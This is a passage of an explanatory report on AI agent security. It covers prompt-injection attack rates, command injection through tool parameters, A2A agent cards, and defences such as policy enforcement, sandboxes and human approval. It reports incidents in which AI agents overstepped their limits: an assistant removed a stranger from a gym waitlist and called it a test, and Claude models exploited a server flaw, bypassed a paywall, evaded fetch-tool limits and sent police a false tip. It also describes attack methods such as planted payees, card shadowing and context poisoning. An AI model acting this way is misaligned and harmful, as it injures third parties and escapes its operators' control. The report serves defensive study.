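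Christodorescu and colleagues collected 11 attacks on real agents, including products from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and listed the security principles each one violated. The attacks most often violated secure information flow, the rule that data from a protected place shouldn't end up somewhere less protected. Several also relied on agents having more access than they needed, as in the GitHub case.

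### Why a low success rate can still be too high

Invariant's demonstration shows that the GitHub leak could happen, but not how often, because Invariant doesn't report how many times it tried the attack. It also used Claude 4 Opus, which is an old model by now, so the result provides little evidence of how today's models would respond to the same text.

An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the tester measured it. One tester may try a single fixed text, while another revises the text after every failure. The agent may have its usual safeguards or none, and it may be reading email, browsing the web or editing code. Some testers count every attempt separately, while others count an agent as beaten if any one of a hundred attempts works. The success rate against the same agent could be 1% by the first method and more than 60% by the second.

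To see why, take an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, who point out that a check that correctly refuses unauthorized access 99% of the time leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit. They chose the numbers to illustrate the point and didn't measure them. Suppose that each injection attempt has a 1% chance of success, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next. The chance that a given attempt fails is 0.99. The chance that all of *n* attempts fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times, so:

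chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

For 100 attempts, 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37, which leaves a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. Here is the same calculation for other rates:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If each attempt is ten times less likely to succeed, the attacker needs roughly ten times as many attempts. That is a real improvement if attempts are expensive or easy to notice, but it helps much less if the attacker can post issues or send emails for free and nobody investigates failed attempts.

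The assumption that attempts are independent is rarely quite true. A 1% average could mean that one attack text in a hundred works every time and the other 99 never do. An attacker who kept resending a single text, chosen at random, would then have a 1% chance of success however often they sent it. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the table's figures. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that attackers can use search and optimization methods to find inputs that look harmless but still get a model to break its rules. A test that makes 100 attempts is therefore much better evidence than a figure calculated from a single-attempt rate.

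If 1,000 agents read the same hostile page and each has a 1% chance of obeying it, the attacker can expect ten victims on average, whether or not the agents' responses are independent. The risk may still seem small to someone running only one of those agents.

### When a value becomes a command

An agent can also do harm by sending a value that the tool's code handles badly. Suppose the airline's server has a tool that finds bookings by surname, and the model fills in "O'Brien". A careless developer might have the server paste the name directly into a database query. In many query languages, an apostrophe marks the end of a piece of text, so the database treats "O" as the name and the rest as part of the query.

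If the customer's name really is O'Brien, the search probably just fails. But an attacker who controls the value can write the rest of it as a valid instruction, and the database may then reveal or delete other customers' records. Similarly, if a server puts a file name into an operating system command, an attacker who controls the name may be able to run programs on the server.

Software developers knew about this flaw long before anyone built agents with language models. The NSA files the MCP cases under four existing entries (CWE-77, CWE-78, CWE-94 and CWE-95) in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of types of software flaw. These entries cover inputs that end up running as commands or code. The usual remedy is for the server to send the database the fixed query and the surname separately, so that the database treats the surname as data and not as part of the command.

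Agents mostly change where an input value comes from. A developer who builds a web form knows to be careful with its input because strangers will type into it. A model may copy a value from an email or a web page, then send it in a correctly formed tool call with a valid token, so the value can look as if it came from the company's own software. The tool's input schema is often little help, because it may only require that a surname be text, and a hostile value can meet that requirement.

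An attacker can therefore combine the two kinds of attack. Someone who can't reach a company's internal server may be able to put a hostile value into a document that the company's agent will read. The agent then sends the value to the server under its own credentials. The model only has to copy what appears to be an ordinary name or reference number, without obeying any instruction.

The NSA reports that attackers, or researchers acting as attackers, exposed sensitive server data by running arbitrary commands through open-source MCP agents that didn't check tool parameters. They sent malformed messages through intended interfaces. The NSA blames missing validation and missing logs but doesn't say how many systems this affected. It also cites MCP Inspector, a program developers use to test their servers, which accepted unverified inputs and let attackers run code remotely until version 0.14.1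 fixed the flaw. Padilla's tests in July 2026 found another example, the document server that passed search text to its database unsafely.

Sending values separately from the command works when the command is fixed and only the values vary. It can't help with a tool that runs whatever command the model writes, because there is no fixed command to keep the values separate from. Pirch and colleagues list shell commands among the tools that agents like OpenClaw can use. The harm such a command can do depends on what it can reach on the machine.

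### The gym booking

In August 2026, an Australian man identified only as Andrew asked his AI assistant to book his morning gym classes, and it booked classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. He was using OpenClaw, reportedly with one of Anthropic's Claude models, according to Information Age, a publication of the Australian Computer Society.

Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waitlist. The assistant removed the person in first place, which moved Andrew from fourth to third. It called this a test, but it did it on the live system, so a real customer lost their place. When Andrew asked it to put the person back, it said it couldn't.

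Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the booking system had no safeguard to prevent one user from cancelling another's reservation. It needed an authorization check to confirm that the place on the waitlist belonged to the account making the request, and to refuse the request if it didn't. Verifying that the request came from Andrew's account wouldn't have been enough. A person could have misused the same flaw, but few gym members would have looked for it.

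A second limit was missing on Andrew's side, where apparently nothing required the assistant to get approval before using its ability to cancel other people's bookings. Andrew could move up the waitlist only if someone ahead of him left or was overtaken, so his question already involved other people's places, even if he didn't think of it that way. The assistant could have explained this and asked before acting.

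The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded the day after ABC News reported the story. It called the behaviour "specification gaming", which means technically achieving a goal but in a way that conflicts with what the user intended. It advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to review their actions, particularly when those actions may affect other users.

The evidence for this case is limited and comes mainly from Andrew's account and his conversation with the assistant, part of which ABC News published. Information Age notes that he works for a company that sells AI products, which made many readers suspicious. The Directorate's notice cites the ABC's report and doesn't mention an investigation of its own. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the latest models from the leading developers "will usually reject such kinds of behaviour",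 and that nobody had specified which model Andrew used. The case is a plausible illustration, but it can't show how often agents do this.

### Anthropic's own incidents

Anthropic's report on its own models, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), provides stronger evidence. It describes four kinds of behaviour on real websites and systems. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its own page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic describes the impact of the cases it has found so far as minimal.

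Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model's job was to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, and one of the pages was about the murder and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description of a suspect. It submitted the form without a name or contact details.

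According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had barred the model from signing in to sites, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things and sending anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. A false tip is harmful but doesn't destroy anything, so the model could send one without clearly breaking any of these rules. A list of forbidden actions allows everything that isn't on it, and Anthropic couldn't know in advance which pages the model would visit.

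The police could hardly have closed this gap themselves. Unlike a gym, which can require that people cancel only their own bookings, a police force that wants anonymous tips has to accept forms from people it can't identify. Anthropic would have had to limit the agent instead, for example by running the exercise on copies of web pages or blocking submissions to real ones.

The tip was marked as spam, and no detective followed it up. But Anthropic didn't discover the incident until 28 September, and the police department called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. That matters for judging the model, but someone reading the tip couldn't have known it.

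In other cases, the model had a real task and ran into an obstacle. Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis, and it ended up using an injection flaw to run commands on the university's server. Attackers exploit the same general type of flaw through unchecked parameters. During a researcher's statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 took data from a state agency's database without paying the fee. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* appears to report the same case. In that report, the data were total vote counts, and Claude neither viewed nor changed any voter registration records.

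In both cases, the outside system and Anthropic both lacked limits. The university's server let an outside caller run commands, and the agency's database evidently gave out data without checking that anyone had paid. On Anthropic's side, the agents could send requests to outside systems without anyone approving that particular use. Asking the researcher whether to pay the fee would have taken a few minutes.

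Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. Much of an agent's usefulness also comes from persistence. If a flight search fails, the travel assistant should try another airport or date, but not another customer's account. Both can look like ways around an obstacle unless something distinguishes them.

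Anthropic considers these cases significantly less severe than the break-ins during cybersecurity tests that it disclosed in July and September. Its September assessment of the break-ins found two recurring problems. Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Better information about its surroundings might have corrected the first problem, but an agent that knows its actions are real and continues anyway needs a limit it can't override.

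## What can stop a harmful action as it is attempted?

When the gym assistant tried to remove a stranger from the waitlist, nothing blocked the request. Complete mediation, a computer security rule from 1975, requires a system to check every access to every object. Under a companion rule, the system denies access by default and lists what it permits instead of what it forbids. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic listed the forbidden actions instead.

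Surapani and colleagues apply complete mediation to agents at the tool call, when a model's output can affect the outside world. At a policy enforcement point outside the model, a program allows or refuses each proposed action. For example, the model can propose any payment, but only those the program allows reach the payment tool.

### One payment, two outcomes

Suppose the traveller has asked for one return flight to Tokyo for up to €1,200. The operator's policy adds that money may go only to payees that the traveller named or the operator approved. The assistant finds a €940 fare and proposes to pay the airline. In another version of events, it first reads a fare comparison page where an attacker has planted a cheaper fare and a bank account number, and it proposes to send €890 there. Here are the two decisions, with invented figures:

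| Check | Payment to the airline | Payment to the planted account |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | The assistant, for this traveller | The assistant, for this traveller |
| Which tool? | Payment, which the task needs | Payment, which the task needs |
| Which values? | €940 to the airline | €890 to an unknown account |
| What limit? | One payment of up to €1,200, none made yet | One payment of up to €1,200, none made yet |
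| Where did the payee come from? | The operator's approved list | A web page that strangers can edit |
| Decision | Allowed | Refused |

The planted payment would pass a check of identity, tool and amount, and it's €50 cheaper. Only the account number's outside source shows that something is wrong. The policy still lets the assistant use outside information, such as the airline's €940 price. An outsider can influence the price, up to the limit, but can't choose who gets the money.

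The enforcement point also has to keep a record of the calls it has allowed. If it checked each call in isolation, it would approve five payments of €940 just as it would approve one.

### Permissions that go stale

Checking an agent's permissions at each request can stop harmful actions that a single check at start-up would allow. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate this with an invented customer-support agent that sorts tickets and looks up account information. The organisation adds another company's scheduling component without a thorough review and grants broad access at start-up. When an attacker later compromises the component, the agent still relies on the permission decisions stored at start-up, so the attacker can use account-management functions that should have required a new check for each request. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle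 billing and refunds, because they are poorly separated from the support agent.

The start-up check established whether the agent and its components could have access in general. That check ran before the ticket existed, so it couldn't establish whether a particular ticket justified changing a particular customer's account. Repeating it later wouldn't help much, since a compromised component can keep its old name and permissions. The new check has to test whether the current task justifies the action. For example, a question about opening hours doesn't justify a refund.

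The guidance recommends a central service that verifies identity and authorization for every request. It also recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. If the central service goes down, following that advice could halt the support desk, which is inconvenient but safer than relying on old approvals.

### Rules for each action

Writing the policy is harder for an agent than for an ordinary app with a fixed job. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on one issue in a software project. The agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. Clearing the agent's context before setting them would be safe, but the agent would forget what it had done. Otherwise, whatever sets the new permissions has to do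 so with strangers' text already in the context.

The check also has to happen at a level where it is clear what an action does. Many browser agents act through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks can't easily distinguish a payment from a search. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system called ceLLMate that instead checks the web requests those clicks produce.

A simple rule can stop many attacks. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) tests a tool, ContrAgent, on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with hostile instructions planted in the data. ContrAgent marks any value from a tool's output as untrusted. It then blocks any call that would change something and has an untrusted target, unless the task legitimately needs that target. In replays of recorded runs, this cut the attack success rate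 from 18.0% to 5.3%, with a false-positive rate of 0.8%. Each check took 0.16 milliseconds.

Of the attacks it missed, 82% involved no harmful tool call. They distracted the agent from its work or changed its written answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. The other 18% led the agent to make a harmful call with legitimate values. In the travel example, the agent might pay the right airline for the wrong flight.

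*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is designed to reduce the work of writing rules. A language model drafts them from tool specifications, records of normal tasks, and successful attacks. A solver, a program for checking logical statements, then searches for a combination of circumstances in which the rules would violate a stated security requirement. If it finds one, the model revises the rules. Administrators confirm the final set, and an ordinary program applies it to each call. On two sets of tests, ActGov made attacks succeed less often while preserving the agents' ability to do their tasks.

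The solver's proof covers the rules but not all the facts they depend on. A language model must still judge some of those facts, such as whether an account number came from an untrusted source. If it judges wrongly, a correct rule can allow the payment. Zhang and colleagues limit the model to a fixed set of answers, which reduces the ways it can err but doesn't eliminate errors.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured errors in a similar step. A model read tools' descriptions and sorted them by consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. Yan simulated a ban on each category. The bans missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked, although the test set deliberately included ambiguous tools. None of the descriptions was intentionally misleading, so a malicious server could probably get more tools past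 the bans.

### Keeping instructions and data apart

The planted payment failed because the enforcement point could identify the source of the account number. An agent that puts everything into one context easily loses track of where each piece of data came from.

One early remedy, spotlighting, puts markers around untrusted text so that the model will treat it as data, but the model can still ignore them. In ContrAgent's comparison, which used OpenAI's older GPT-4o model, 41.7% of attacks succeeded despite spotlighting.

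CaMeL, a design from 2025, separates the two more strictly by using two models. One model reads the user's request and writes the plan as a short program before it has seen any untrusted text. The other reads web pages, emails and tool results but can't call tools. The software running the program tracks where each value came from and checks it before a tool call.

The travel assistant's program might search for flights, pick the cheapest one under €1,200 and pay the airline. A hostile hotel listing can't add a step that forwards the user's email, but it can still supply false information, such as a fake fare that might change which flight looks cheapest.

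*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo while still completing many tasks. But it notes that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something, whereas real tasks often do. For example, if a visa service says that visitors need a return ticket, an agent whose plan includes only a one-way ticket has to change it.

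Li and colleagues built AgentDyn to test this. Its 60 tasks cover shopping, software projects and daily life, and take about seven steps on average. Every task requires replanning and includes at least one helpful instruction from an outside source, such as a checkout page that asks the user to log in. Combining the tasks with planted attacks gives 560 test cases.

Almost all of the ten defences tested on open-ended tasks were either too weak or blocked too much legitimate work. Spotlighting was too weak. Two filters that scan incoming text, ProtectAI and PIGuard, couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from hostile ones, and the agents using them completed almost nothing. CaMeL also lost most of its usefulness. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) cites its score on these tasks as zero.

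Li and colleagues' comparison of defences used GPT-4o. A newer model would surely write better plans, but even an excellent planner can't account for information it hasn't read unless it anticipates every possible answer.

CaMeL also needs the format of a tool's output before calling the tool, because the program that will process the output already exists. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several agents, found that the tools in its tests had no descriptions of their output formats. The researchers had to add them to get reasonable results, though they consider this a modest, one-time job. MCP lets servers provide this information in an output schema but doesn't require it.

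### Agent-Sentry and the cost of blocking

Agent-Sentry, from March 2026, lets the agent change its plan and checks each action against what the agent normally does. It has three layers:

1. A classifier looks at the order of the tool calls and the source of each value. It allows the action, blocks it or marks it as ambiguous.
2. For ambiguous actions, a lookup checks whether sensitive values, such as recipients and account numbers, appeared in earlier harmless runs and came from a trusted source.
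3. If that doesn't settle the matter, a language model compares the action with the user's request and makes the final decision.

The source of a value matters because a list of approved recipients isn't enough. In one example from Sequeira and colleagues, some users want to email Lily, but in another task an attacker wants the agent to email her. Putting Lily on the list would let the attack through, while leaving her off would block the legitimate emails. Agent-Sentry can check whether the user asked to email her.

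Sequeira and colleagues compared Agent-Sentry with CaMeL and with Progent, which applies written rules to tools and their inputs. They used recorded runs from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, including 126 harmless runs and 544 successful attacks. They tested two versions of the first layer, one with hand-designed rules and one with a machine-learning classifier.

| Defence | Harmless runs allowed | Successful attacks blocked | Seconds per run |
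|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 31.0% | 99.3% | 26.6 |
| Progent | 93.7% | 88.4% | 4.3 |
| Agent-Sentry with rules, tested on new runs | 87.1% | 93.2% | 5.5 |
| Agent-Sentry with machine learning, tested on new runs | 69.1% | 91.2% | 4.3 |
| Agent-Sentry with rules, tested on the runs used to build it | 95.1% | 94.3% | 5.5 |

The paper's abstract gives the figures in the last row. Sequeira and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair because the other two systems' policies also cover all the tools and data in the tests. But the tests on new runs are much better evidence of how a defence will handle a company's future tasks. In those tests, Agent-Sentry blocked more attacks than Progent but also more legitimate work, so neither was clearly better.

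The machine-learning version did far better on a larger set of 5,380 runs that Sequeira and colleagues created. It allowed 96.4% of harmless runs and blocked 96.8% of attacks, and it needed the language model for only 3.1% of decisions. When they trained it on that set and tested it on the AgentDojo and AgentDyn runs, it allowed only 64.4% of harmless runs. This suggests that Agent-Sentry could work well for an agent that does similar tasks over time and has plenty of past records, but would often block harmless work by an agent that keeps getting new kinds of tasks.

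Agent-Sentry also relies partly on the agent's own model to report where each value came from, and an attacker may already be influencing that model. The system checks these reports against the original text where it can, but Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that this only reduces the problem.

The tests of ContrAgent and Agent-Sentry replayed recorded runs, so they can't show what an agent would do after one of its actions is refused. The agent may look for another way to finish its task, as Anthropic's incidents showed.

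### Sandboxes and limited network access

A sandbox restricts which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach, and it needs no information about the task to do this. For example, if the sandbox contains no tax returns, a hostile instruction can't make the agent leak them from there.

Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. They ran each agent in a separate virtual machine and monitored the operating system to see what happened. They counted an attack as successful if it worked within three attempts.

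Five of the attacks targeted things a sandbox should protect, such as stored credentials and the agent's own settings. All five worked on OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default. Only one worked on IronClaw and one on NemoClaw, and Pirch and colleagues attribute these two failures to minor mistakes. None worked on Nanobot, but the researchers had turned on its sandbox, which is off by default. IronClaw's design has another gap, because it sandboxes tools it calls directly but not tools it calls through an MCP server.

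Network limits stop an agent from contacting addresses outside an approved list. Of the four agents, only NemoClaw refused to fetch arbitrary web pages, but all four sent messages to people they shouldn't have contacted and let one user extract another user's data. A personal assistant has to be able to send messages, so messaging can't be blocked completely. And a sandbox around the whole agent doesn't separate the users who share it.

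Data can also leave through an approved address. In the GitHub case, the agent leaked private information in a pull request on GitHub, which coding agents usually need to reach. A network filter that allowed GitHub would have let the leak through unless it also examined the content.

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains why sandboxes and policy checks are both needed. An operating system can control whether an agent writes to a file, but it has no information about whether the text came from the user or from a poisoned memory. A policy check on tool calls can approve a tool's inputs, but the tool may then start another program that does something else. Many of these checks also run in the same process as the agent, so an attacker who takes control of the agent may be able to tamper with them. The paper proposes a layer that would link each approved call to what the operating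 system then allows.

### Asking a person first

A person can catch a problem that no rule anticipated, such as a payment for the wrong week. But this works only if they understand the request and are willing to refuse it.

Yan's study tested this with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. Yan compared three ways of giving permission:

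| Method | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model reviews each action and asks the person about some | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person sets rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 39.6% |

All three groups let through many unrequested actions. The people who set rules chose "ask" 81% of the time, so they had to make most decisions later. They approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw, yet felt as much in control as the other groups did.

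The reviewing model flagged all seven unrequested actions, but people then approved 46% of them. Refusing every flagged action would have blocked all seven, along with three of the 11 necessary ones.

Yan didn't count an action as acceptable just because a participant approved it, though some participants may have wanted the lounge pass. Participants' own money and messages weren't at risk, which may have made them less careful. The group with rules included some people recruited later, without random assignment.

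The study isn't good evidence of approval fatigue, the tendency to approve requests carelessly after seeing too many. It lasted about 11 minutes, and the group with the most prompts blocked the most unrequested actions. Coding agents can ask for approval far more often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases, the prompt didn't explain what the action would do. For example, a request to run a script may not show what's in the script.

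These reports show that people switch off approval when it becomes a nuisance, but not how often this happens among all users. They also don't show whether people judge requests less carefully after seeing many of them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a November study of software developers, offers the hypothesis that they do, for others to test.

Asking the user for approval less often, but with better information, seems more promising than asking about every action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask the user to approve a whole plan, and others that ask only about risky actions. The paper, published in May, found no products using the second method. By August, Yan was describing coding agents that combined fixed rules with automated review, which is at least close to the second method.

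The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend human approval for actions that are hard to reverse or have a large impact. They add that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions these are. Otherwise, an attacker who misleads the agent could also persuade it that no approval is needed.

### When attackers adapt

Most of these tests used fixed attacks, but a real attacker can study a defence and try something else. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests defences against such attackers by generating new attacks. In one test, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a recent model, resisted the standard attack more than 90% of the time with no added defence. Adding the PIGuard filter reduced that attack's success rate to zero. AutoDojo's attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time with the filter in place, more often than the standard attack had without it.

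The filter also made the agent less useful. When there was no attack, the model completed 89.5% of its tasks without PIGuard but only 54.4% with it, a drop of more than a third. A test that used only the standard attack would show perfect security and miss both this loss and the agent's remaining vulnerability.

Attacks are also more likely to succeed when the user leaves more decisions to the agent. "Pay this airline €940" leaves an attacker fewer choices to influence than "sort out my trip". In AutoDojo's banking tests on an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the user had fully specified the task and 66.7% when the user had left the choice of action open. The number of cases was small, but the same general pattern appeared in the other tests.

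Sequeira and colleagues tried three fixed wordings of the planted instructions, and Agent-Sentry blocked between 90.8% and 92.3% of attacks with each. This suggests that its decisions don't depend much on wording, but it doesn't show how well the system would stop an attacker who knows how it works. The researchers say it won't reliably stop an attack that hides a false value inside normal-looking content, such as a convincing fake invoice.

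Rules about consequences should be harder to evade than filters, because rewording a message doesn't change a spending limit or add a payee to an approved list. An attacker can still look for harmful actions that the rules allow, or try to feed false information to the sources the rules rely on.

### Training the model or limiting it from outside

Developers can also train a model to follow the user and disregard instructions in outside material. Unlike external checks, this training can help in situations that no policy covers. For example, a check on tool calls wouldn't stop an instruction planted in an email from making the model summarize the email falsely, but a model that resists the instruction can still write an accurate summary. Training may also interfere less with legitimate work. In AutoDojo's test, DeepSeek-v4-Pro resisted most standard attacks while completing nearly nine in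 ten tasks, though the test can't show how much of that resistance came from training against injection.

Christodorescu and colleagues point out that training makes a forbidden action less likely but can't rule it out, and that an attacker can choose much of what the model reads. Pirch and colleagues therefore treat the model the way an operating system treats its users, limiting its actions because it may make mistakes or be tricked.

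External limits can also rely on models. CaMeL needs one to write its plan, ActGov needs one to judge some of the facts, and Agent-Sentry uses one for the hardest cases. The strongest limits, such as a maximum payment or a sandbox without the user's private files, depend least on a model's judgement.

Training and external limits work well together, since a better-trained model makes fewer harmful requests for the limits to block. But external limits matter more where a mistake would be serious or permanent. They can also stop mistakes that involve no attacker, like the one on the gym's waitlist.

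## How do agents recognise and instruct one another?

The limits described so far apply to an agent's own actions. When the travel assistant sends its visa question to another company's agent, it has only a card that the visa agent's owner wrote, a network connection, and whatever comes back over that connection.

A2A's first stable version, 1.0, came out in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare's (2026) guide for developers, describes the protocol as of 17 August, when 1.0 was still current. Older software remains in use. The JavaScript development kit didn't fully support 1.0 until 22 July, and an agent must treat any request without a version number as version 0.3.

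The Agentic AI Foundation reports that Huawei uses A2A to connect its phone assistant, Celia, with the agents inside apps. WeChat is adding support so that phone assistants can start messages and calls, with what the foundation calls "dual authorization". If an app's agent accepted an impostor's requests, the impostor could contact people in the user's name.

### An A2A exchange, step by step

Version 1.0 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* sets out the exchange. For the visa question, it works like this:

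1. The assistant finds the visa agent's card at a fixed path on the visa service's web domain, in a catalogue of agents, or in its own settings.
2. If the card has a signature, the assistant can check it. It sets the signature aside, puts the rest of the card into a standard form, and uses the signer's public key to confirm that nobody has changed the contents.
3. The assistant picks the first address on the card that it can use. If it can't use any of them, it stops, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. It then gets a credential through another system, such as OAuth.
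4. The assistant asks whether a Dutch citizen needs a visa for a week in Tokyo. It sends the credential with this message and every later one, and the visa agent checks the credential each time.
5. The visa agent answers directly or opens a task and gives it an ID. The task's state changes from "submitted" to "working". If the visa agent needs the travel dates, it changes the state to "input required", and the assistant replies under the same ID.
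6. Meanwhile, the assistant can ask for updates, keep a connection open to receive them, or supply a web address where the visa agent will send them.
7. The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. A completed task can include text, data or files as its result. It accepts no further messages, so a follow-up question needs a new task.

### What A2A requires and what it only permits

| Protection | Status in version 1.0 |
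|---|---|
| Encrypting connections in production | Required |
| Checking the caller's credentials on every request | Required, using the methods the card declares |
| Checking what the caller may access on every request | Required, but each agent sets its own rules |
| Checking the certificate of the agent being called | Recommended |
| Verifying a card's signature before trusting the card | Recommended |
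| Limiting how many requests a caller can send | Recommended |
| Signing a card | Optional |
| Detecting duplicate messages | Optional |

Clients should verify at least one signature before trusting an agent's card, but owners don't have to sign their cards, so a strict client would have to avoid every agent with an unsigned card. In AG2, a framework for building agents, developers have to turn on signing and verification separately, according to AG2's *Card Signing*. Ghumare advises developers who plan only one security improvement this quarter to choose verification.

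The second row of the table also has a weakness when a card declares no sign-in method, because the visa agent then has little to check. One of the specification's sample cards declares none, though it illustrates a different feature and may be abridged.

### Four separate questions

When a message arrives from another agent, the recipient needs to ask four questions. Each protection answers only some of them:

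| Question | What helps to answer it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Is the channel private? | Encryption | The agent at the other end is an impostor |
| Is the sender genuine? | Authentication of both sides | A genuine agent asks for something it shouldn't have |
| May it ask for this? | Authorization rules | A permitted message contains a false or hostile line |
| Is the content safe to act on? | Checks on the content and on the actions it leads to | A convincing falsehood passes the checks |

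A2A connections use TLS, the encryption behind secure websites, which prevents outsiders on the network from reading messages or altering them unnoticed. TLS can also help the assistant identify the visa service, because the service presents a certificate showing that it controls its web domain. If the assistant doesn't check the certificate, it may send encrypted messages to an impostor.

A certificate check identifies only the visa service. With mutual authentication, the assistant also proves its identity, either with its own certificate or with another credential such as an access token. Neither check is conclusive, because someone who stole the assistant's bearer token would also pass, and an impostor could have a valid certificate for a domain that looks like the visa service's.

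Neither protection determines what a genuine agent may ask for. The specification requires the visa agent to check whether the assistant may see a task or use a skill. But the visa agent can also ask the assistant for information, and it may go beyond a reasonable request, such as a passport number, and ask for a month of the traveller's emails. A2A leaves the assistant to decide what to provide.

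Encryption and authentication don't examine what a message means either. TLS protects a hostile sentence from alteration just as well as a useful one.

### Impostors and misleading cards

A client fetches an agent's card before it has any reason to trust the agent. According to AG2, an attacker who alters or replaces the card can send the client's requests to a different machine, remove a sign-in requirement, or advertise abilities the real agent lacks.

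Ghumare describes two attacks that the security company Palo Alto Networks identified. In the first, the attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address. Palo Alto Networks calls this shadowing, but Invariant Labs used that word for a different attack, on tool descriptions. In the second, context poisoning, the card's descriptions or example requests contain hostile instructions that end up in the client model's context. Ghumare calls these "field cases" but doesn't describe any victims or give success rates.

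A signature can stop shadowing if the assistant already knows which key belongs to the visa service. But the signature may come with the address of the key for checking it. An impostor who replaces the whole card can sign the new one with their own key and give that key's address. The check then succeeds, but it proves only that the card hasn't changed since the impostor signed it. To prevent this, a client can keep its own list of trusted keys, which the specification allows but doesn't require.

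Ghumare, writing on the Agentic AI Foundation's website, says that a signature protects a card's integrity, and that the client must decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key. This is a better description than the foundation's own, which says signed cards provide "cryptographic identity verification", because a key by itself doesn't identify anyone the client knows.

A signature also doesn't protect against a dishonest owner. Skills on a card have names, tags and examples but no formal meaning, so developers must write their own matching rules or use a model to choose which agent suits a task. If they use a model, owners can oversell their agents just as they can oversell tools.

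A trusted registry could link each agent's name to its key and address, so the assistant wouldn't have to rely on the card for this information. A2A has no standard registry, and Ghumare says that organisations with many agents must build or buy their own. As with tool registries, the protection would depend on what the registry checks. For example, proof that a visa company owns its agent wouldn't show that the agent gives honest answers.

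### Replayed messages

Suppose the assistant asks the visa agent to submit an application and pay the fee. If an attacker obtains that message and resends it, the visa agent might pay twice. TLS normally stops someone on the network from replaying recorded traffic, but it doesn't protect a message that leaks after decryption, for example from a log.

Each A2A message has an ID, but the specification doesn't require the receiving agent to use it to detect duplicates, so the assistant can't assume that a repeated request is harmless. As with MCP, a lost connection can lead to a repeated request even without an attacker.

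Signed, time-limited messages offer stronger protection. The sender signs the content together with a unique number, the intended recipient and an expiry time. The recipient refuses any message that has expired, names another agent or has a number it has already seen. It only has to remember each number until the message expires. A2A defines signatures for cards but not for individual messages, so agents that want this protection have to arrange it separately.

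When the visa agent sends updates to a web address, it must try to deliver each one at least once, so duplicates are normal. Ghumare advises clients to make repeated updates harmless and to use a different secret token each time they register an address. The client must also check the sender's credentials. The client chooses the address, which puts the visa agent at risk too. The agent should refuse addresses inside private networks, as an authorization server should before fetching a client's metadata document.

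The specification requires agents to check each caller's access, so a task ID alone shouldn't let someone read the task. If the caller has no access, the agent shouldn't reveal whether the task exists. Otherwise, a stranger could find real tasks by trying IDs and comparing the error messages.

### Instructions that pass from one agent to the next

Suppose the visa agent reads a web page where an attacker has planted instructions for agents. The visa agent might not follow the instructions but still copy them into its answer. The travel assistant then receives the attacker's words over a private connection, from the genuine visa agent, in reply to a question the assistant asked. The message is dangerous even though the answers to the first three questions are all satisfactory.

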